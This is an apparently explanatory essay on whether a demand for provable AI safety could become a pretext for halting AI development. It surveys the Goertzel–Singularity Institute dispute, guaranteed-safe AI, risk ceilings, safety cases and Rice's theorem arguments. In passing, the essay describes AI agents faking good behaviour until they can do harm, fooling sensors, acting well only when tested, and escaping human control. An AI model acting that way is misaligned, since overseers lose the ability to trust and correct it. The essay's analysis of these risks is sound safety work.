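# Whether demanding perfect AI safety could become a pretext for halting AI development

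## The question and where it came from

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think nobody should build the most advanced systems until someone has proved that they will not harm humanity. One reply from developers is that no such proof exists and perhaps none ever will, so the demand amounts to an order to stop for good. Some critics also suspect that the people making the demand wanted to stop AI all along, and ask for proof because it sounds more respectable than asking for a permanent ban.

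Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can handle roughly the range of mental tasks that a person can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. "Advanced AI" covers both. People in this dispute are mostly concerned about loss of control, where humans can no longer correct a system or switch it off. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe the usual route to it, in which an AI improves itself "beyond our capacity to control it". One proposed remedy is to give the system human goals before that happens, but Muehlhauser and Helm worry that people find it very hard to specify what they want.

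A safety standard specifies what a developer must show, how strongly, and to whom, before building or releasing a system. Mathematical proof is about the strictest standard possible. A moratorium is a halt to an activity, and it is de facto when it results from a rule that is not labeled a ban. For example, a city that requires taxi drivers to hold a certificate that no office issues has in effect banned taxis. A pretext is a reason someone gives in place of the real one because it sounds more acceptable.

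### Goertzel against the "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Ben Goertzel became the first to state the complaint in full. He was an AI researcher building OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the institute and was still one of its advisors. The institute and his company had jointly provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008.

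The dispute began with a blog post of October 10, in which Goertzel (2010) estimated that a team of 33 people in the United States could build an "AGI toddler" in five years for about $25 million. He expected to go much further from there. He did not have the funds, and an anonymous reader was glad, because nobody had yet solved the problem of "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that acts for human benefit. In another comment, a reader warned that the future would be lost unless the first AGI came out "exactly right". This reader was open to researchers building experimental systems, provided they did not run them until the theory of Friendliness was complete, and later said, with an apology, that they hoped Goertzel would either change his mind or fail. Goertzel replied that he had never seen a rigorous argument for any of this. He added that alchemy also had fundamental unsolved problems,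 and that the world moved on without solving them.

His long answer followed on October 29. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who progresses toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely bring about the end of the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from what he had heard and read around the institute. It has four ingredients:

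1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with only roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something that has little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself over and over, its intelligence grows massively, and people have little hope of stopping it.
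4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very likely produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he had objected in the earlier comment thread that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He thought human values seemed robust, given how much they have changed over time. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would be likely to end if it began from a system that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the odds would depend on features that researchers had yet to discover by experiment.

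That admission deserves more attention than it got. Someone could accept the arguments about random minds, fragile values and fast takeoffs and conclude only that AGI is dangerous and needs a great deal of testing. The demand to prove safety or stop depends on a further belief, that a takeoff from any unproved design very likely ends in disaster. Goertzel offered no counter-argument to that belief. He said, fairly, that the other side had not made its case, which is a good reason to reject near-certainty of doom but does much less to show that we are safe.

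Goertzel reports that commenters swamped his blog, saying that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One told him that going ahead when "not 100% sure that it's safe" amounted to "committing the Holocaust". He guessed that this person had no direct tie to the institute, but a number of others wrote similar things, some by private email. He agreed that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or publish theory about how to build AGI, and should work only on finding a design that they could prove good in advance. By his account, the institute's own researchers followed this rule and did no practical AGI work.

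Goertzel objected partly because he thought nobody could supply the proof, for technical reasons involving physics, computing power and the vagueness of the word "safety". He also argued that people would die because of the delay. Many people die each day, he wrote, and advanced AGI could help to cure disease and guard against other dangerous technologies. He answered the Holocaust comparison with a half-joking one of his own, saying that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, "you're killing my grandma". He concluded that responsible development does not mean halting until somebody settles "ill-defined, likely-unsolvable" theoretical issues to the satisfaction of everybody or of some elite group.

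That conclusion combines three complaints. If the task is ill-defined, a developer cannot tell when it is finished. If it is unsolvable, the developer cannot finish it even with a perfect definition. And if a small group has to be satisfied, that group decides how long the halt lasts.

Goertzel called the Scary Idea "potentially a harmful one" and was glad that few people believed it. In the post, he did not call it dishonest or suggest that people at the institute wanted to stop AI for some other reason and were using the demand for proof as an excuse. He credited them with doing a useful service by bringing such ideas to attention. The accusation of pretext came later and is much more serious.

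### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel proposed that researchers start by building early-stage AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, rather than waiting for proof. They would study the systems' ethics and cognition empirically and work toward a solid theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and keep dangerous technology in check, or pause AGI development because of the risks.

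Goertzel rejected only a halt that comes before the evidence. He himself states the obvious reply, that on the Scary Idea even the early systems are too dangerous to build, because one of them might take off while people are still studying it. His plan depends on his confidence that this will not happen.

It has another weakness that he does not mention. In the same post he writes that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, it is hard to see what use the option of a pause would be. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that once a breakthrough makes human-level AGI look close, its value will be too obvious for a ban to work, since some nations may prohibit the research but others will continue, and outsiders will struggle to detect who is cheating. Before such a breakthrough, they say, governments would have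 no workable way to separate AGI research from the ordinary software that their economies and armies rely on. On that view, there is never really a time when a collective halt is feasible. Someone who thinks a halt may turn out to be necessary could take this as a reason to ask for one early.

### The institute's reply

The institute answered in 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, held a written exchange with Goertzel. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition without one. Muehlhauser came close to admitting this. He wrote on March 11 that the idea was commonly held at the institute, which confirms that Goertzel had not been attacking a straw man. He added that nobody had published a clear, formal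 argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing.

Goertzel's tone had sharpened by then. He described a pattern he said he had seen for years in conversations with people from the institute. Anna Salamon, who worked with Muehlhauser, had told a class of his that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he pressed her, she fell back on saying that the risk was above zero and that with such stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. (He was paraphrasing from memory.) Goertzel did not think it intellectually honest to announce a confident conclusion and then retreat to a platitude. His accusation was about overstated confidence, not a hidden aim. He blamed "zealots" for the nasty comments on his blog and explicitly excused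 the institute's leaders. He also said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive to humanity.

Muehlhauser gave a short argument in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. He said that an intelligent system makes plans to reach its final goals, and that many systems will pursue the same intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. If programmers hard-wire rules against those aims, he argued, a superhuman system will look for a way around the rules. Because what humans want is complex, fragile and unclear even to themselves, such a system will almost certainly steer the world toward something else. Goertzel replied that "a wide range" of goals is far from nearly all feasible ones, and that an outcome that is possible in principle may be very unlikely in a system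 that people design carefully and raise well. Neither persuaded the other, though Goertzel conceded that his own hopes for OpenCog also rested more on intuition than on argument.

Goertzel closed the exchange by observing that in a modern democratic society, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, while stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He noted that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted a halt. Goertzel's remark seems right as a description of politics, but it is less clear whether it is a good rule for AGI. Society lets people start projects on a hunch partly because they usually bear most of the loss if the projects fail, but in the case Muehlhauser feared, everyone would bear it. The demand for proof reverses Goertzel's rule by requiring the builder to supply the ironclad argument.

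Goertzel has not changed his mind about the main point. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira, 2026), he said he would use an imaginary dial to halve the time to every AI research breakthrough, reasoning that his own group would still get there first. His support for acceleration depends on who builds the system and how. He still thinks that nobody will solve the safety of self-modifying systems "by theory alone", and he now has small experiments to cite. His team's agents sometimes break their own code when rewriting it, so the team has them test changes on a copy first. He also concedes that he has no proof that a barely human-level system would keep its good goals as it modified itself, and he thinks the most dangerous stretch is between that level and superintelligence.

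### Three separate questions

People who argue about this tend to run three questions together.

Whether anyone can meet the standard is a technical question, and the answer depends heavily on what "shown to be safe" means. It could mean a guarantee about every future action of a superintelligence, or good evidence that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Goertzel's doubts are about the guarantee.

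An unmet safety standard does not automatically amount to a ban. Goertzel and Pitt think guaranteed Friendliness is unachievable, but they deny that the only alternatives are throttling AGI development and proceeding recklessly, and they propose nine ways to make Friendliness more likely. Whether a missing proof stops development depends on how much force the demand for it has and what happens while the proof is missing. In 2010 the demand had only moral force, so Goertzel's critics could call him a mass murderer but could not make him stop. A law that imposed the same condition could force developers to stop.

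**Is the ban the real aim?** This question is about what particular people want, and neither of the other answers settles it. The commenters of 2010 seem sincere, since they said openly that they wanted no nearly working AGI until a theory of Friendliness was finished. An older episode is harder to interpret. Goertzel told Shapira that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, once gave a talk at Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, urging the staff to stop what they were doing. He also recalls that Yudkowsky believed in those early years that only he himself knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence. If Goertzel's memory is accurate, Yudkowsky may have meant that the staff should leave the work to someone who could do it safely, rather than that nobody should do it. But Goertzel was recalling a rival more than twenty years later, and he had his own interests, first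 a company to run and later a project to fund.

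## What "shown to be safe" can mean

Suppose a city wants to run its water treatment plant with an AI agent, a system that takes actions itself rather than only answering questions. The agent would read the sensors, set the chlorine dose, and open and close valves. Before the city switches it on, the council asks the developer to show that it is safe. The developer could interpret that request in at least five ways, which the table lists from strictest to loosest.

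| Standard | What the developer has to claim | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The agent can never cause harm | Nobody is in a position to |
| Proof under stated assumptions | The agent always keeps the water within written limits, provided the plant behaves as a mathematical model of it predicts | A proof-checking program, plus the people who approve the limits and the model |
| Ceiling on risk | The agent will let unsafe water out less often than a stated rate | A regulator |
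| Safety case | The agent is safe enough for this plant, for reasons set out in full | A reviewer, such as a regulator or an industry committee |
| Reasonable care | The developer took the precautions that a careful developer would take | Usually a court, after something has gone wrong |

### Certainty

If we take the words literally, the commenter who wanted Goertzel to be 100% sure was asking for certainty. At the water plant, the developer would have to rule out every harmful outcome, including the ones nobody has thought of. A technician might wire two valves backwards, or a new pollutant might arrive that no sensor detects. Testing cannot rule these out, because tomorrow may differ from every day in the test. A proof cannot either, because its assumptions about the plant may be wrong. A plant with human operators fails this standard too.

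*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of stating what "safe" means and ways of describing the world in which the system acts. At the top of the first scale is a statement that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". At the top of the second is a guarantee that holds in every possible world, so no description is necessary. Certainty about safety would require both. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers might reach the top of the second scale for something like a sensor, but not for anything that involves human society.

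### Proof under stated assumptions

What Dalrymple and colleagues actually propose is more modest. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts.

1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the water plant, it would cover how chlorine spreads and decays in the pipes, how long a valve takes to close, and how far the sensors can be off.
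2. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Here it might be that chlorine at the outlet stays between two limits and that pressure never drops below a floor.
3. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world as the model describes it.

The third part is a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets its specification.

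A plant's operators are hard to model because people are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list everything an operator might do, without trying to predict which action they will take, and that the proof should hold for every action on the list. A proof that holds even if an operator presses any button at any time would be valuable, but engineers may have to remove some of the controls before such a proof is possible.

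The water plant is an easy example because chlorine and pressure are simple to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a much harder one, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

The world model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much this weakens a proof. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the agent issues one command a minute, or 525,600 a year, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. Then even a flawless proof supports only about 59% confidence that the plant will stay within its limits for a year. With a one-in-a-billion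 chance of error, the figure is about 99.95%. These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities could be much higher, since many errors in a model would do no harm. But "guaranteed" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use even includes systems whose guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification.

An earlier paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), proposes using mathematical proofs to control what machines can do. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking it takes little computation, so the recipient does not have to trust whoever wrote it, even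 if the writer is an AI that may be trying to deceive them. The paper also proposes hardware that would not run any code without the right proof, and would extend the same requirement to drones, laboratory machines and critical infrastructure.

At the plant, the chlorine pump would reject any command that arrived without a proof that the dose was within limits. Nobody would need to understand how the agent worked, because the pump would check the command rather than the agent. This seems to be the most practical version of the idea. But it only guards against what the specification covers, so an agent could keep the chlorine within limits and still email the plant's passwords to a stranger.

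Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: finding the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the really hard ones. As an example of success they gave seL4, the core of an operating system, which people had verified "with gargantuan effort". AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so that obstacle has shrunk. Someone still has to decide what to specify, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to stay in charge of that step, with AI helping.

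Two of their remarks bear on the suspicion that requiring proof is a ban in disguise. They expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI models, because the insides of such networks are too messy to verify. A law that required proof-carrying code now would therefore shut those models out until somebody could convert what the models have learned into cleaner programs. They also openly say that the machinery for checking proofs could slow the technology down, writing that control over AI chips and the factories that make them could "limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI".

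For the most capable general-purpose models, proof is still mostly a research goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company handles its models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. None of these is a mathematical proof about the model. OpenAI also says that, given the current state of research, it cannot yet rely on training alone to prevent harm.

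### A ceiling on risk

People who accept that some danger will always remain can set a limit on residual risk, the chance of serious harm that remains after all safety measures. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) give the example of nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. If the city used that figure, the developer would have to show that the agent will let unsafe water out less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

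Wasil and colleagues propose regulating high-risk AI through a method they call "affirmative safety." A regulator lists the kinds of disaster it is worried about and sets a maximum acceptable risk for each. The developer must then present a case that its activities stay below every maximum. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, it cannot go ahead if the evidence is missing. If the burden were on others, the developer could go ahead until someone demonstrated a danger.

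The paper gives some example ceilings: 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, the same for biological weapons made with AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. It presents these numbers only as illustrations and does not say what period they cover, though a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is very different from the same risk per century. Joshua Clymer and David Krueger, who helped to write the paper, also helped to write *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), where the example ceiling for a catastrophe is 0.1% over the period in which the system is in use, a hundred times looser than 1 in 100,000. The papers define their disasters differently and neither proposes a final number, but it is fair to conclude that nobody has yet worked out what the ceiling should be.

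Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could satisfy a regulator. Behavioral evidence comes from what the model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps train an AI on a task, and an expert then checks whether the AI learned the task or only learned to say what the novice wanted to hear. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. For instance, a developer might have to pick out the deceptive models from a group that all give identical answers. Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the system, and could include formal proofs. The regulator could also examine the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. Much of this was still hypothetical in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of few formal safety guarantees for frontier models, and of no research findings on models' internal workings that would meaningfully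 strengthen the case that a model is safe.

Showing by testing alone that a system rarely fails takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, if conditions stay the same. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million miles, testers would need about three million miles without a failure. For a water agent allowed at most one failure in 10,000 years, the same calculation gives about 30,000 years of failure-free operation. Simulators could supply some of that, but the result would then depend on how accurate they are.

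Engineers usually get around this by combining parts. If two chlorine sensors each fail on one day in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. Dalrymple and colleagues give this kind of reasoning as an example of how to get stronger bounds than testing allows. The reasoning doesn't hold when the failures have a common cause, such as a bug in software that both sensors run. An AI agent could be a worse common cause, since it might work out how to fool both sensors.

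Dalrymple and colleagues also note that even careful testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during tests. They therefore expect testing to be too weak for the most dangerous systems. But they also offer an encouraging comparison with bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A limit on failures that seems impossible to meet while a technology is poorly understood may later be met routinely.

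### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. The developer writes the argument, and a reviewer accepts it or sends it back. The argument may contain a number or a proof, but it can also rest on engineering judgment, as long as the developer sets out the reasoning for others to challenge.

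Clymer and colleagues worked out how to do this for advanced AI. The developer describes the whole setup, including the software and people around the model, and says which outcomes are unacceptable. It then justifies its assumptions about where the system will operate, divides the setup into smaller parts, and estimates the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. At the plant, one unacceptable outcome would be poisoned water reaching homes. The developer would argue first that the agent cannot cause this alone, and then that the agent and the billing system cannot cause it together.

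Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer might use. The simplest is inability, which holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if nobody restrains it. To support this, a "red team" plays the attacker, listing ways to do harm and designing test tasks that any such attack would require. For the water agent, one task might be silencing an alarm in a simulated plant. The developer then trains the agent to do the task, and if the agent still fails, the argument holds up. But the red team may have overlooked a method, and somebody may later connect the agent to software that makes it more capable.

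If the agent could do harm, the developer can argue from control, claiming that safeguards around the agent would stop it. The plant might have a mechanical stop on the chlorine pump and a person who has to approve large changes. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to assume that the agent is trying its best to cause a catastrophe, and to show that it would still fail. That becomes harder as agents get smarter, because the red team has to anticipate everything the agent could think of.

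In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the agent won't poison the town even though it could. The developer supports this by testing the agent in many situations and arguing that its good behavior will continue. But a record flood might produce readings unlike any in the tests, or some rare input might set off a disastrous response. Worse, the agent might be faking good behavior until it gets a good opportunity to do harm. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling out such faking in advanced systems would probably take fundamental research advances.

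Clymer and colleagues expect that once AI systems become too complex for people to assess, developers will use deference, in which AI advisors judge whether other AI systems are safe. But somebody must first show that the advisors are trustworthy.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen arguments on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. A reviewer in 2024 could therefore have accepted a good safety case for a modest water agent and rejected every available safety case for a superintelligence by the same standard.

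Safety engineers have a different criticism of AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues say that AI researchers borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In aviation and nuclear power, work on the safety case starts before anyone builds the system and continues until it is retired. AI safety cases, they say, mostly come at the end, when a developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not because test planes fail to crash. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a rubber stamp. Requiring safety cases might halt AI development, but the requirement can also fail by approving every system.

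Frontier developers now widely use the term "safety case." Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put safety cases in their safety policies, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the method to training. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

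The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. Under the November document, a model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

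This is some evidence that "show it first" does not have to mean "never", since OpenAI has taken on a duty of this kind and is still training and releasing models. However, the company wrote the standard, writes the cases and picks the reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four outside organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But a company that applies a standard to itself can always choose one it can meet, so OpenAI's experience is weak evidence of what a strict outside reviewer would do.

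### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct. It is used in negligence cases, where a court asks whether someone took the precautions a sensible person in the same position would have taken. The final version of California's SB 1047, an AI bill that failed in 2024, used similar wording.

If the water agent poisoned a neighborhood, the court would look at the developer's test records, its response to warnings, and what other developers of such systems normally do. A developer with good answers might win the case even though people had died. The standard of reasonable care does not require anyone to claim that the agent is safe, and a developer can meet it on the day it starts work. The standard works best when good practice is well established and someone survives to sue, but neither condition can be safely assumed for superintelligence.

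### Hearing one standard and meaning another

Of the meanings listed, only certainty matches the "logically perfect" AI that critics sometimes say safety advocates want. Even a flawless proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and those can be false. A ceiling on risk explicitly allows some harm, as does the "safe enough" standard in a safety case.

Tegmark and Omohundro use "prove" in two senses. They define proof as a mathematical theorem, but they also compare their policy with drug approval, where a company has to "prove" to government experts that a new medicine meets certain safety standards. Drug companies do that with clinical trials, which yield statistics, and plenty of approved medicines have serious side effects. A reader who goes by the comparison might conclude that AI needs a demanding regulator, but the paper's actual proposal follows the definition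 and would bar anyone from running an AI model without a theorem.

A campaigner who says that nobody should build superintelligence until its makers have shown that it is safe may have something like a nuclear license in mind. A developer may take this as a demand for certainty and reply that nothing is ever certain. That is true, but it doesn't answer the campaigner, because regulators license reactors without being certain that they are safe. Goertzel's critics did want a proof, so he did not misunderstand them in this way. But his objections have much less force against the kind of risk ceiling that Wasil and colleagues suggest.

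People can also mishear in the other direction, because the weaker standards often depend on a word like "acceptable". *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a promise to make an "affirmative case" that the developer has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes a long search of the literature for what must be true before a paused lab may resume. The search found no numbers except on protecting model files from theft, and the usual phrase was again "reduced to an acceptable level".

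OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One of its principles is that developers should not go past certain levels of capability without "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Someone who took "demonstrating" to mean proving could read that principle as a ban. The education writer Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

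## Can advanced AI be proved safe?

Goertzel thought that nobody could prove an AGI safe. If he was right, a law requiring proof would permanently ban AGI, whatever its sponsors intended. Others have since made the stronger claim that mathematics rules out such a proof. The theorems they cite are correct but don't support that conclusion. The real obstacles are less clear-cut, and one of them became much smaller in 2026.

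### Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish. Suppose somebody had a checker that could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "finish" and finishing if the prediction is "loop". The checker is wrong about this program either way. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and they call a question undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

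In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever output the number 7, though it is easy to check whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, because length is a property of the code.

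The proof turns any such question into the halting problem. In the water plant example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the command "open the chlorine valve fully". The proof then takes any program A and any input for it.

1. Write a new program, T, which runs A on that input, throws away the result, and then outputs the valve command.
2. If A finishes, T reaches its last line and outputs the command. If A runs forever, T never gets there.
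3. Give the text of T to the checker. It will report that T opens the valve exactly when A finishes.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no such checker. For any other property, replace the last line of T with a program that has the property. (If programs that run forever happen to have it, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

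### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use a program whose last line harms humans. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running the AI's program R on input D, the state of the world, will harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run in that case and allows it otherwise. With both functions, people could safely contain any AI.

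Alfonseca and colleagues then define a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T and afterward calls a routine named HarmHumans. T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm hurts people if and only if T finishes. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem.

So far, this result is about checking every possible program. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence and the world it acts in are so complex that its program must be able to simulate any other program. They also assume that the superintelligence can perform at least one harmful operation. Checking such a machine in every situation would then mean checking every program.

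The paper's argument is more careful than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability rules out predicting every program, but some programs can still be predicted. They conclude that, at best, people judging whether a machine is harmful will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." They also point out that people use their phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that we can be so relaxed about superintelligence. But an arbitrarily small error rate would satisfy any regulator who sets a nonzero limit on risk. The theorem conflicts only with a demand for zero errors, though it doesn't show how to reduce the error rate.

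### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that nobody can have both complete control of it and complete safety.

He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car drives to the gym without being told to, because a workout would do the passenger good.

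Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control: an AI ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys whether or not it follows the order. He argues that an AI under delegated control, acting on what wiser, better-informed humans would want, would serve those imaginary people rather than us, and would have to change us or overrule us. He treats the other two kinds of control as trade-offs that guarantee neither control nor safety.

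The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves very little, because a human employee can't carry it out either, and an AI that answers it with an error message has harmed nobody. The argument about delegated control is better, because people have good reason to fear a machine that overrules them for their own benefit. But it falls well short of proving that every arrangement ends badly, since it describes a conflict between getting what you ask for and being protected from it, which doctors and their patients also face.

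Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. One from control theory holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. He infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, since they cannot model one. This would matter if we had to control every detail of what the system did, but some limits work without a model of the system. For example, a mechanical stop on a chlorine pump limits the dose without modeling the agent. It is less clear whether anyone can find a similar stop for everything a superintelligence might do.

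Much of Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on how much safety he requires. He writes that where humanity's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and he puts the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible. If only perfect safety is acceptable and perfect safety is impossible, nobody should ever build a superintelligence, so someone who demands 100% safety on those grounds is asking for a permanent ban. Yampolskiy at least states both premises openly. He also weakens them by accepting a form of partial safety when he allows that people could give up some of an AI's capability in return for control, and that the result "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

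He quotes Muehlhauser, who led the institute that Goertzel attacked, as writing that terms like "provable safety" and "provable friendliness" should not be read as 100% guarantees, because we can never be certain that our formal reasoning contains no errors. So the institute's director did not take "provable" to mean "certain", though the commenters on Goertzel's blog may have.

### One program at a time

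The main reply to the impossibility arguments came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a group that takes the dangers of AI seriously. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on every program, while a developer needs to understand only the program it has built. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER's own example is a program that is easy to predict because it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

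A slightly longer program shows how such a proof works.

1. Take any whole number, zero or greater.
2. If the number is 0, stop.
3. Otherwise subtract 1 and go back to step 2.

This program always halts, because each pass reduces the number by 1 and a whole number can't keep shrinking without reaching zero. The argument covers infinitely many inputs without anyone having to run the program. Programmers use the same method on much larger programs by finding a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever.

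The best evidence for CSER's reply is an example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose themselves. To show how hard containment would be in practice, they used "busy beavers", which are tiny programs that do as much as possible before they stop. Finding the one that does the most among programs of a given size requires working out which of the others never stop. They reported that about 40 programs of one small size, five "states", were still unresolved. People believed that these ran forever, but nobody had proved it.

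*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs stops, and a computer checked the whole proof. The longest-running program that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990, the researcher Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

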